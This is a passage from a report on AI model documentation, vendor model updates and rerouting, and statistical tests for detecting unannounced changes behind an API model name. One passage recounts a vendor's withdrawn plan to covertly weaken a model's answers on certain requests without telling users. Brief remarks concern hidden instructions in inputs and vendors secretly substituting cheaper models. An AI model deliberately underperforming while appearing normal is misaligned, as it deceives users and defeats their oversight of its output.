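Here *N* is 1,000, *s*ᵢ is the score of CV number *i* under one name and *s*ᵢ′ is its score under the other. If the card reports *D* = 0, the name may never have made a difference, or changing it may have lowered half the scores by eight points and raised the other half by eight. In the second case, an applicant who scored 64 might have scored 72 under the other name and reached the recruiter, even though the published average shows no bias.

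Mitchell and colleagues recommend that cards for scoring systems also report the spread of the results, for example as a standard deviation. In this example the standard deviation would be about eight points, so the bank would know that names mattered, but not whether the name had helped or hurt this applicant.

Accuracy figures have the same problem. If a model agreed with experienced recruiters on 92% of test CVs, the bank could say that its process usually works. But the model would probably disagree with recruiters more often about borderline applicants than about obviously unsuitable ones, and 64 is close to the threshold of 70, so the chance of a mistake here may be well above 8%. Even the exact chance of a mistake would not give the applicant a reason for the score.

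The average also depends on the vendor's tests, which used different prompts and documents from those in the applicant's case. Breaking the results down by group, as the original model card requires, makes them more informative about people like the applicant, but they are still results for other people.

### How much do vendors disclose?

The most systematic measurement covers whole companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rated 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose, from the sources of their training data to the effects of their models on society. Seven companies reported on their own practices when asked, and the researchers gathered the information for the other six. The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down about 17 points from 2024 and close to the average of 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, while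 xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven that averaged 36.

Part of the fall comes from changes in measurement, since the team rewrote the indicators for 2025 and rated several companies, including xAI, for the first time. But scores also mostly fell for companies it had rated before: Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. These comparisons still mix old and new indicators, so the clearest evidence of a real decline is that some companies stopped publishing information they had previously published. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

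For a bank reading test results, the findings on evaluations matter more than the total scores. Wan and colleagues found that companies test their main models extensively but often give too little detail for others to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so a bank cannot tell how much of a good result may reflect memorization. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, so a bank that cares about disclosure has some choice of vendor. But even a vendor with a perfect score would have disclosed only its own practices, not the reasons for individual outputs.

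Cards that developers write for models they share publicly have similar gaps. Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, drew 43 ethical requirements from 26 guidelines, three documentation frameworks, three earlier studies of model cards and ten actual cards. They then recorded which requirements each source covered. All ten cards covered the quality of the data, the training process or the results. Descriptions of what makes a model more or less accurate were scarce, although the original template has a section for them. Overall, developers concentrated on capabilities and reliability and neglected explainability, fairness and users' autonomy.

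Ten cards are a small sample, and the selection favoured good ones. Earlier studies had praised five of them, and the other five were for the most popular models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The analysis recorded whether each requirement was present, not how well the card met it. It did not cover the long system cards that vendors such as Anthropic publish, so its figures are weak evidence of what the bank would find there. But the neglected topics are the ones an applicant would ask about.

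For *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 people who use generative AI, 94 who build it or build products with it, and 56 policymakers and policy experts between October 2025 and April 2026. Only 28% of the users said that current transparency practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 53% of the builders and 49% of the policymakers. The groups largely agreed on what transparency is for, above all accuracy and privacy, so the difference lies mainly in the transparency they get.

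The survey also asked about 13 specific features, including plain-language explanations, public documentation and ways to contest an outcome. For each one, Smith and colleagues converted the average importance rating to a scale from 0 to 100, then subtracted the percentage of people who said they had the feature. The gaps were considerably larger for users than for builders, but their size is only a rough guide because a rating and a percentage of people measure different things. The team also recruited many of the policymakers through personal contacts.

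The survey covered people who had chosen to use an AI tool and could look at its answers. It left out people like the applicant, who never used the model and may not know which model scored the CV or that the model has a card.

### What a card is for

A deployer could reasonably conclude that these cards are of little use to it. Hundreds of pages on weapons and cyberattacks do not help a recruiter, for example, and no page explains why a candidate received a particular score.

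The reply is that developers write cards to describe what a model is fit for and what risks it carries, not to explain individual outputs. Google Research's *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting*, which presents software for producing cards, describes them as helping developers decide whether a model suits their use. By that standard, a card can be quite useful to the bank, because it can show what the bank knew when it decided to use a model and chose this one, and which warnings it had read. The system card for Opus 5.5 would be good evidence that the bank should have protected its process against hidden instructions.

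The reply is mostly right, but the original proposal by Mitchell and colleagues also listed people affected by a model among the card's readers, and suggested that they could use the card to understand the model better or to pursue remedies. A card can help someone pursue a remedy without explaining any output. If a vendor warned against using its model to judge individuals and the bank did so anyway, the applicant could cite the warning in a complaint without knowing where the 64 came from.

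One of the 488 guiding questions in the checklist that Punzi and colleagues wrote with Intesa Sanpaolo is what the scoring system aims for and how it computes the result, including the parts that third-party components perform. The examples of evidence they suggest include the vendor's model card. A card can show which model performs the scoring and how well it did on tests, but not how the model turns a CV into a number, so a file containing only the card would leave half the question unanswered.

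Mitchell and colleagues also warned that a card's accuracy and usefulness depend on the integrity of its creators. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards well enough to prevent misleading ones, and recommended outside audits and adversarial testing as well.

### What the AI Act adds

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to prepare two sets of documentation. The fuller set, described in Annex XI, is for national authorities and the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models. The shorter set, described in Annex XII, is for downstream providers, and the model provider may withhold trade secrets and other confidential business information from it. The bank, most likely a downstream provider, can ask for the shorter set.

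The Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which providers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply, includes a Model Documentation Form. According to Punzi and colleagues, the form encourages providers to record details such as a model's intended purpose, its known limitations and what a customer needs to integrate it. The form otherwise largely follows the two annexes, so its main contribution is a common format.

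| Item | Who gets it | What the bank could do with it | What the bank would still lack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annex XI: detailed specification of the model and its training | Authorities only | Nothing directly | The document itself |
| Annex XI: reasons for key design choices, and the assumptions behind them | Authorities only | Nothing directly | Any account of what the vendor trained the model to favour |
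| Annex XII: general information on the model and its development | Downstream providers | Describe in its files what kind of model it uses | How the model weighs a CV |
| Annex XII: where the data came from | Downstream providers | Look for obvious gaps, such as languages | Whether any of the data affected this score |
| Form: intended purpose | Downstream providers | Check whether the vendor foresees the scoring of people | Evidence that the model does this well |
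| Form: known limitations | Downstream providers | Plan its own tests and checks | Limitations that appear only with its prompt and its applicants |
| Form: integration requirements | Downstream providers | Connect the model correctly | Which model served a given request, and what the filters did |

Punzi and colleagues criticise this arrangement because the downstream provider has to show that the finished system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk uses, but gets less documentation than the authorities, who receive the details that would help it do so. A recital says that downstream providers should have a good understanding of the model, which suggests that the legislators expected more than a formality. Signing the code is optional, and a provider that doesn't sign may demonstrate compliance in other ways, so vendors keep considerable discretion over what they share. A bank that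 wants more information has to negotiate for it in its contract.

There is a case for the split, since supervisors need detail to supervise, and a vendor that sent its training methods to thousands of customers could not keep them secret for long. The dispute also matters less for the applicant than for the bank. Access to the Annex XI file would improve the bank's risk assessment, because the bank would learn why the vendor made its design choices and could look for their effects on CVs. But the file, like a model card, would describe the model in general, not how it handled the applicant's CV.

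### Documenting where a model came from

Vendors usually use other models to write training examples, filter data, rate answers or check outputs, and any of these models can pass on its faults. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from Anthropic's technical report on Claude 4. Anthropic inadvertently trained an initial version of the model on hallucinated outputs from Claude 3, and that version produced the same hallucinations.

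Hong and colleagues propose that developers document this ancestry in a model map, a graph with arrows showing how websites, datasets, benchmarks, models and AI services influenced one another. Each arrow has one of 13 types. Some types concern data, such as training on a dataset. Others concern models, such as training one model to imitate another's outputs, or having one model monitor another's output while customers use it. The monitoring type matters to the bank because it covers influences on a reply that arise after training.

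To test the idea, the team built maps by hand for 15 families of models, some with downloadable weights and some available only through their makers. They recorded 2,778 dependencies among 1,161 items, some of them nine steps from the finished model. The map for OLMo 3 alone has 681 items and 1,357 dependencies. The team stopped tracing at websites, AI services and other foundation models. The maps contain only what developers had disclosed, so a short map may mean that a model has a simple history or that its vendor disclosed little.

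A map of how models are related could help the bank choose how to check its scores. Suppose the bank ran each CV through another vendor's model and treated agreement as reassurance. If both models had learned from the outputs of the same older model, they might share its biases, such as marking down applicants with a gap in employment, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed. The bank could learn this from the two models' cards only if both vendors named the older model.

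Model maps are still a proposal, and drawing one takes a lot of work even when the vendor discloses its sources. The bank could use a complete map to identify which earlier models might have shaped the score of 64. It would need evidence about how the model processed this CV to learn whether any of them had.

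## How can the vendor's model change, and what is the deployer told?

A system card describes a model as the vendor tested it before release, but the bank may keep using that model for a year or more. During that time the vendor can replace the model's weights, alter the software around them, or point the model's name to a different model, all without any change to the bank's own code. If one applicant scored 64 in June and another with a nearly identical CV scored 71 in October, the two scores may have come from different systems.

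In the formula *s* = *M*(*p*, *j*, *c*), the bank can keep its instructions *p* and the job description *j* fixed indefinitely, but the vendor limits how far it can do the same with the model *M*.

### What a model name refers to

Every API request includes a model name. Some names always refer to the same snapshot, a fixed version of the model. Others are aliases, which the vendor can point to a newer snapshot at any time. Customers can't reliably tell from the name which kind they are using.

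OpenAI uses both kinds of name. Its GPT-5 model has the plain name gpt-5 and the dated name gpt-5-2025-08-07, which identifies the August 2025 snapshot. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, requests to gpt-5.6 go to gpt-5.6-sol, one of three models in that family. The name chat-latest refers to whatever model ChatGPT's paying users currently get, and OpenAI switched it to a different model on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. OpenAI recommends its other models for production use, so a bank that screens applicants through chat-latest goes against that advice.

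Anthropic changed its naming convention with the Claude 4.6 generation, according to its *Model IDs and versioning*. For older models, the dated name is the snapshot and the shorter, undated name is an alias. From 4.6 on, the undated name is itself the snapshot. So claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed version. Anthropic calls it a common misconception that the newer names point to the latest version. An auditor who knew only the older rule might see claude-opus-5-5 in the bank's logs and wrongly conclude that the bank had not specified a fixed version.

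Google openly changes which model some names refer to. According to its Gemini API release notes, it pointed gemini-flash-latest to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. But Google Cloud, which sells the same models through a separate platform, listed gemini-2.5-pro as an "auto-updated alias" for a stable version that was also named gemini-2.5-pro. A customer who recorded that name could not have said whether it referred to the fixed version or the alias.

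### New weights under an old name

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, regularly puts a new model behind an existing name. DeepSeek's *Change Log* lists three such updates in the second half of 2026. On 31 July the company replaced the model behind deepseek-v4-flash with one of the same size and design that had gone through the final stages of training again. It replaced the model behind deepseek-v4-pro on 13 August, and the one behind deepseek-flash on 17 October. Each time it told customers that they could call the model exactly as before. The older name deepseek-chat stood for at least ten versions between May 2024 and April 2026.

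The differences between versions can be large. After the October update, the model's score rose from 36.8 to 42.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and from 31.2 to 42.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. DeepSeek also shortened the model's answers. A bank can't tell from these changes whether the new version scores CVs higher or lower than the old one, and a better model could easily score more strictly. Anyone comparing applicants from September with applicants from November would be comparing scores from two different models.

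DeepSeek nearly made a bigger change in September. On 10 September it announced that from 04:00 UTC on 14 September it would answer all V4 Pro requests with the newer V4.1 Flash, at V4.1 Flash prices, until it launched a V4.1 Pro (DeepSeek, 2026). It also notified API users, as TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) reported. Customers had less than four days to test a replacement.

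DeepSeek then dropped the plan, writing in its change log that it would continue to serve V4 Pro after 14 September "in response to user demand", with billing unchanged. But the original announcement still describes the rerouting as going ahead. A bank that relied on the announcement, or on the news report, would record the wrong model for every decision it made with V4 Pro after that date. Customers of the cheaper V4 Flash did get a different model, because DeepSeek retired V4 Flash and "temporarily" sends its requests to V4.1 Flash.

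### Changes around fixed weights

Anthropic is stricter and does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID. It releases updated versions under new IDs. If the bank uses claude-opus-5-5, it can record that the same weights scored every applicant.

However, Anthropic adds that the serving infrastructure can change, including the request router, the safety classifiers (which check requests for prohibited content) and the sampling logic (which picks the output words). Updates to these occasionally cause "minor differences in observable behavior", and Anthropic tells customers that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause if a stable model starts to behave unexpectedly. It does not promise there to announce such updates. A difference that is minor for most customers may matter to the bank, because a drop from 71 to 69 is enough to trigger a rejection email. The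 bank has no way of noticing such a change unless it tests the model regularly.

A vendor can change how a model behaves without changing its name, and safety filters are the clearest public example. In June 2026 a journalist asked Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?", and the filter passed the question to a less capable model. Soon afterwards, the same question got a normal answer, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. If an organisation uses a model to score applicants, a filter change like this could affect some of them and not others, depending on the day they applied.

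Unlike that filter, another of Fable 5's original safeguards did not notify the user. When Anthropic released the model on 9 June, its system card described a measure against requests to help develop frontier AI models, for example by building the infrastructure to train them. Willison (2026) quoted the original wording, which said the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Under that wording, Fable would not hand over to another model. Anthropic would instead make Fable less effective, and might do so by modifying the prompt, adding steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal numbers as it computes) or applying a small set of additionally trained weights.

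Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Within hours, researchers and developers accused the company of secret sabotage. Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. It confirmed in the card's change log of 11 June that it had replaced the original safeguard with one that falls back to an Opus model.

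The bank's scores were probably unaffected, because a CV for a credit analyst's job would hardly have counted as frontier AI development. But for about two days, a customer of the vendor could have received a deliberately weakened answer under the correct model name, with no refusal that the customer could log. The bank could have learned this only from the system card.

### Default settings and prompts in the vendor's tools

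Many organisations use a vendor's finished product instead of calling the API, so the vendor also chooses the settings and writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. Such choices made Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, worse in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes, all of which also affected the Claude Agent SDK (a kit for building agents) and Claude Cowork.

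On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which sets how long the model works on a problem before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes worked so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the product, but most users kept the new default, and many complained that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

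On 26 March Anthropic introduced a change meant to make it cheaper to resume old sessions by deleting the model's earlier reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software deleted the reasoning again at every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had started. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. The bug had passed human code review, automated code review and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April. It published no figure for the size of the effect.

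On 16 April, the day it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt one by one, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

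The changes did not affect the API, so a bank that sent its CVs straight to Opus 4.6 through it would have received the same quality of service throughout, while a recruiter who summarised CVs in Claude Cowork might not have. The weights were the same in both cases, so the model's name would not have distinguished them. The first change took effect in early March, and Anthropic gave its full explanation in late April. Part of the delay arose because the changes overlapped and affected different users at different times, and Anthropic could not at first tell the complaints apart from normal variation in feedback. Neither its own staff's use of the tool nor its tests initially reproduced the problem. A customer could hardly be expected to confirm such a decline faster than the vendor did.

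The 3% figure is also a weak guide to the effect on CV scoring, because it comes from a single coding evaluation, which Anthropic does not name. CV scoring could be unaffected or affected more strongly. The 100-word limit, for instance, might matter little when the model gives a single number but quite a lot when it writes an assessment of a candidate.

### Companies between the vendor and the deployer

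A deployer may also reach the model through another company. Amazon and Google both offer Anthropic's models, for example, and partners that run the service themselves set their own retirement dates, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Model identifiers also differ by platform. Those on Amazon's Bedrock service include "anthropic." before the model name, and can start with a further prefix such as "global." or "us.". The bank's file should state which platform the bank used, because the same model can still be available on one and gone from another.

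NekroAgent, a small service that passes requests on to other companies' models, says in its notice *Model Deprecations & Discontinuations & Redirections* that it will redirect older models to newer ones once the original vendor discontinues them. It may also start charging customers the newer model's price without notifying them. Large cloud providers may behave differently, but this example shows that the model named in a customer's request isn't always the one that answers. A bank that bought a finished CV-screening product would depend on its supplier in a similar way, since the supplier chooses the model and decides whether to mention a switch.

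### What a changelog entry leaves out

Vendors announce most planned changes in a changelog, a dated list of updates, but some entries give customers little detail. In its entry for 24 November, OpenAI states that it updated chat-latest, which points to the latest model in ChatGPT and will keep changing. OpenAI does not identify the new model or describe any difference in behaviour. The August and October entries are worded almost identically. If the bank had used chat-latest on 1 November, an auditor could establish that the model was the version in use between 7 October and 24 November, but not which model it was.

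OpenAI gave more detail about a fault on 25 September, an encoding bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna perform worse on images. It had fixed the bug, and it recommended that customers who send images rerun their evaluations and retry the affected work. This would matter to the bank if applicants uploaded scanned CVs and the software passed them to the model as images. A model that misread a blurred date could record five years of experience as two.

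But OpenAI did not say how much worse the models had been, which kinds of image were most affected, or when the bug began. The changelog shows that OpenAI released both models on 22 September, so even customers who started using them that day had at most three days of faulty results. It is harder to tell how large the fault was or which images it affected most, so the bank would have to rescore every scanned CV from those days to find out whether the fault had moved anyone across the threshold of 70. Having read OpenAI's advice to retry affected work, the bank could hardly justify leaving the rejections from those days alone.

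DeepSeek's changelog entries include test scores, and Google's entries about retired models list the old model and its replacement. No vendor reports how a change affected a task like the bank's, and none could do so for every customer's prompt. The bank can use a changelog to decide when to recheck its own results, if someone there reads it and notes the date.

### Retirement

Eventually the vendor withdraws a snapshot altogether. The three largest American vendors handle this differently.

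| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google, Gemini API |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum notice | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants and image models, sometimes two weeks for previews | 60 days for publicly released models | No general minimum in the release notes; in 2026, from no advance notice to more than three months |
| How customers find out | Email, documentation, and a shutdown date that software can look up | Documentation, and email for active customers of Anthropic's own API | Release notes and a deprecations page |
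| What happens to a request afterwards | The standard API rejects it | It fails with an error | For several recent models, a newer model answers it |

OpenAI will shut down its August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. It gave six months' notice, on 11 June, and recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement. It reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. On 14 October, OpenAI announced that several snapshots of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, three months later. It did not explain why its six-month minimum notice period did not apply.

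Anthropic has kept to its shorter minimum, giving 61 days' notice for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (30 September to 30 November) and exactly 60 for Claude Opus 4.5. Two months is not long for a bank that has to choose a replacement, test it for bias and get it approved. A vendor can revise these published policies unless its contract with the customer fixes the notice period.

Google redirects requests for some withdrawn models to a different model, which is more convenient but makes record-keeping harder. On 18 September Google wrote that its Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and that it would continue to serve them until further notice. On 2 November it deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since 1 December it has answered requests for gemini-2.5-pro with Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's notices. Google also redirected requests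 for Gemini 3.7 Flash in October, eight weeks after releasing it, and its release notes contain no earlier warning. It will do the same with Gemini 4 Argon on 15 December, nine weeks after that model became generally available.

Vendors use the word "deprecated" differently. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a deprecated model still answers requests until its retirement date. When Google announced in October that it had deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, another model was already answering in its place. A bank whose rule is to replace deprecated models within 30 days would act in time with OpenAI and Anthropic but too late with Google.

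Rerouting keeps the service working for a customer who missed the notice, whereas when Anthropic retires a model, that customer's software stops working. For decisions about people, stopping is arguably better, because an error message at least makes someone choose the new model deliberately. Suppose the bank had used gemini-2.5-pro and that Gemini 3.8 Flash scores CVs three points lower on average. If 18 of 300 applicants would have scored 70, 71 or 72 under the old model, most of them would now get a rejection email, even though the bank had not changed its code. The bank could get some protection by storing the model name in each reply and comparing it with the name it requested, but Google does not state in these notices which of the two names the reply will carry.

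A deployer can also lose controls and evidence when it moves to a new model. Temperature determines how random a model's choice of words is, and cautious deployers have often set it to zero to get more consistent answers. Anthropic removed the setting from the latest version of its API in October 2026, Google deprecated it in July, and GPT-6 Astra does not accept custom values. Astra does not return log probabilities either, so a bank that switched to it would no longer see the probability the model had assigned to the answer "64". Vendors also retire tools around their models. In June OpenAI told customers to move prompts stored on its servers into their own software, and on 30 November it withdrew the storage feature. A bank that had kept its instructions only on OpenAI's servers and missed the deadline might be unable to show what it had asked the model to do.

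Once a vendor retires a model, nobody outside the vendor can rerun an old case on it or test a variation. If the bank used Opus 5.5 for the applicant who scored 64, it can send the same CV to the same snapshot until at least 22 September 2027, the earliest retirement date Anthropic currently gives. The result may differ slightly because of chance and infrastructure changes, but the weights would be the same. The bank could also edit the CV and see how the score changes, which is its best way to find the principles that the Court of Justice wants explained. The six months for which the AI Act requires deployers to keep logs end well before that date, but California requires employers to keep employment data for four years, longer than any of these vendors promises to keep a model running. An employer there could therefore have a complete file on a decision but no way to test any explanation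 of it.

A deployer can sometimes keep access to a model after the vendor retires or replaces it. OpenAI may sell a customer dedicated capacity to keep using a model past its shutdown date. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them available again, but it has given no date. DeepSeek published the weights of V4.1 Flash, so a bank with suitable servers could store a copy and rerun old cases for as long as it wanted. The copy would have to match the model that produced the original result. The weights released on 10 September would not reproduce a score that deepseek-flash gave in November, because DeepSeek replaced the model behind that name on 17 October.

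## Can a deployer detect changes the vendor has not announced?

A changelog covers only what the vendor chooses to announce. To find out whether the system that scored CVs in June is still scoring them in October, the bank has to test the model through the same API it uses for applicants.

Suppose the bank validated the model in June by comparing its scores with recruiters' judgments. Let P₁(y | x) be the probability that the endpoint (the address where the vendor serves the model) gave the answer *y* to the prompt *x* in June, and P₂(y | x) the same probability in October. The bank then tests the hypothesis that nothing has changed:

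H₀: P₁(y | x) = P₂(y | x) for every prompt *x* that matters to the bank

The bank collects answers in both periods and rejects the hypothesis of no change (H₀) if the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. The significance level, often 5%, is the false-alarm rate the bank accepts, and the power is the chance of catching a real change of a given size. Gao, Liang and Guestrin framed the problem this way in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), and later researchers adopted their framing. The bank can compare October with June only if it saved enough answers in June.

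A single different answer to the same prompt does not prove that the model has changed, because vendors usually let the model pick its words partly at random, and the calculation itself also varies. A server processes each request in a batch with other customers' requests, which slightly affects the result, and the next request may go to a different processor. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks, and the log probabilities it returned kept fluctuating around their averages (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). Cai, Shi and colleagues switched off random word choice and sent 100 queries to several commercial services and to their own copies of the same two models, and the answers never matched exactly (*Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, 2025). An unchanged model could therefore give the applicant with 64 points a 66 on the next attempt.

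### Tracking log probabilities

Log probabilities reveal a change much sooner than text does, because each reply includes several precise numbers as well as the word. Chauvin and colleagues use them to detect changes.

1. Send the prompt "x" to the endpoint *N* times in each period. Ask for one word part of output and the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates, usually between 5 and 20 of them.
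2. If a candidate is missing from a reply, fill the gap with the lowest log probability in that reply, since the true value cannot be higher.
3. For each candidate *i*, average the log probabilities in each period, which gives āᵢ⁽¹⁾ and āᵢ⁽²⁾.
4. Average the absolute differences over all *n* candidates: *S* = (1/*n*) Σ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|.
5. Pool the 2*N* replies, shuffle them into two random groups many times and recalculate *S* each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which *S* is at least as large as the real one.

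For example, if three candidates averaged −0.40, −1.30 and −3.00 in June and −0.55, −1.20 and −3.20 in October, *S* would be (0.15 + 0.10 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.15. If 4 of 1,000 shuffles gave an *S* of 0.15 or more, the p-value would be 0.004 and the bank would reject H₀.

A single letter is enough because most modifications alter all of a model's weights, so their effects show up on almost any prompt. Chauvin and colleagues checked this on 290 altered versions of five small models, made by further training, pruning or adding random noise. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.915 at telling altered models from originals. A test using algebra questions scored 0.878, and Model Equality Testing scored 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with this method, $332 with the algebra test and $146 with Model Equality Testing. The models had at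 most 8 billion parameters, so the results are weaker evidence about the much larger models that banks are likely to use.

They then polled 189 endpoints from 10 vendors hourly for more than four months. They compared each set of 24 replies with the next and raised an alarm only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An *S* of 1.0 means the candidates' probabilities shifted by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so they ignored changes far larger than the smallest ones the method could detect in the laboratory.

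The alarm still went off 37 times, on 29 endpoints. In 34 cases the model was open-weight, meaning its maker has published the weights so other companies can host it. This partly reflects the sample, since seven of the ten vendors mainly host such models. But those seven vendors' endpoints also changed more often, with 34 alarms in 31.5 years of combined tracking, or about one per endpoint per year. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had 3 alarms in 11.3 years, none of them from OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

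Chauvin and colleagues wrote to some of the vendors in June and July 2025 about the changes they suspected by then. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly. Nobody confirmed a particular change, so it is unclear how many of the 37 alarms mattered to customers. At least one may have been harmless. On an endpoint run by Chutes, the text of the candidates changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because only the way text is split into word parts had changed.

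### Tests that need only text

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many vendors, returned log probabilities. Anthropic's API did not offer them in March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues. Customers who can't get log probabilities have to look for changes in the text of the answers.

Gao and colleagues send the same 25 prompts to two endpoints, or to one endpoint at two different times, and collect about 10 answers to each prompt. They measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same word part or character. If both sets of answers come from the same model, answers from different sets should be about as similar as answers within one set. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), measures the shortfall:

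MMD = (average similarity within set 1) + (average similarity within set 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

The p-value again comes from shuffling. At a 5% significance level, the test had a median power of 77.4% against altered versions of open-weight models, such as versions that store the weights less precisely to save money. Its power was lower when it compared characters, which are often all that an API returns. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues ran the test on 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of one model differed from the original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

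Cai and colleagues found the test less effective. On smaller models, it detected less precise weights under 20% of the time. On larger models, its detection rate fell to about the false-alarm rate when a fifth of the answers came from the altered version. They also warned that differences in serving software can produce false results. The bank would avoid some of this by comparing the vendor's current answers with its earlier ones, though a routine software update could then trigger the test.

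*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares features of generated texts, such as length, sentiment and range of vocabulary, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution. In one experiment, the feature was how predictable each text was to GPT-2. With 22,000 texts per sample, the test detected a rise of four percentage points in the share of texts from a second model but missed a rise of one point. Few banks would generate that many texts for a routine check.

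*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a much cheaper way to detect unannounced changes. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose the most likely word part, but for some prompts two word parts are practically tied and the answer varies between requests. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the answers disappears. To find these prompts, the researchers send short random inputs three times each and keep those that produce different answers. They then record 50 answers to each of five prompts as a baseline, and each later check takes only three answers per prompt.

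Three answers are weak evidence, because if two word parts are exactly tied, an unchanged model will give the same one all three times in a quarter of checks. The researchers therefore averaged over the prompts, and in their field study they counted a change only if the difference lasted at least four days. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight changes. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

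Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for a vendor that answers only some requests with a cheaper model. They run their own copy of the advertised model and measure how unlikely each returned answer is under that model. After adjusting for the vendor's temperature, they count the answers that are still very unlikely and raise an alarm if there are more than an honest vendor would produce. To set that limit, they had to simulate many legitimate settings. When the simulations left out repetition penalties, which some vendors apply, the test raised a false alarm on the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits of short answers.

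| Test | What the bank needs | Requests per check | Changes caught | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probability tracking (Chauvin and colleagues) | Log probabilities | 10 per period in the laboratory, 24 in the field | A single step of further training | Set by the significance level; unknown in the field study |
| Model Equality Testing (Gao and colleagues) | Saved answers | About 250 per period | Altered open-weight models, with 77.4% median power | 5% by design, but Cai and colleagues found false results across serving software |
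| Text features (Dima and colleagues) | Saved texts | Thousands per period | A four-point shift in a mixture of two models, but not a one-point shift | 5% per feature by design |
| Tied prompts (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues) | Zero temperature and a visible first word | 15, after a baseline of 250 | Often a single step of further training | Depend on the alarm threshold |
| *API-TAIL* (Mei and colleagues) | The model's weights | 200 | Substitution in 10% of requests, with at least 69% power in 13 of 16 settings | At most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints |

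These figures come from different experiments, so they can't be used to rank the tests. Mei and colleagues, for example, found that Model Equality Testing had no power in their setting, where dishonest vendors swapped the model in only 10% of requests and honest vendors varied their settings.

### Changes under a fixed name

OpenAI's older API gives customers a more direct signal, a code called system_fingerprint that comes with each reply and that OpenAI describes as identifying the configuration that served the request. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes between March and May 2026 by sending the same prompt with the same settings to six model names, four of them dated snapshots. No name had a stable code. The steadiest snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-05-13, returned 37 different codes, and the most common one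 accounted for only 18.8% of replies. The name gpt-4.1 returned 223 different codes.

This is good evidence that the software or hardware behind a dated name changes constantly, but not that the weights change. OpenAI has not published exactly what the code depends on. The log-probability study also detected no change in gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between June and December 2025, although Ristea and Mavroudis counted 129 codes for the same snapshot a few months later. Most of these changes may have had little effect on the answers. OpenAI has since marked the code as deprecated and does not return it in its newer API.

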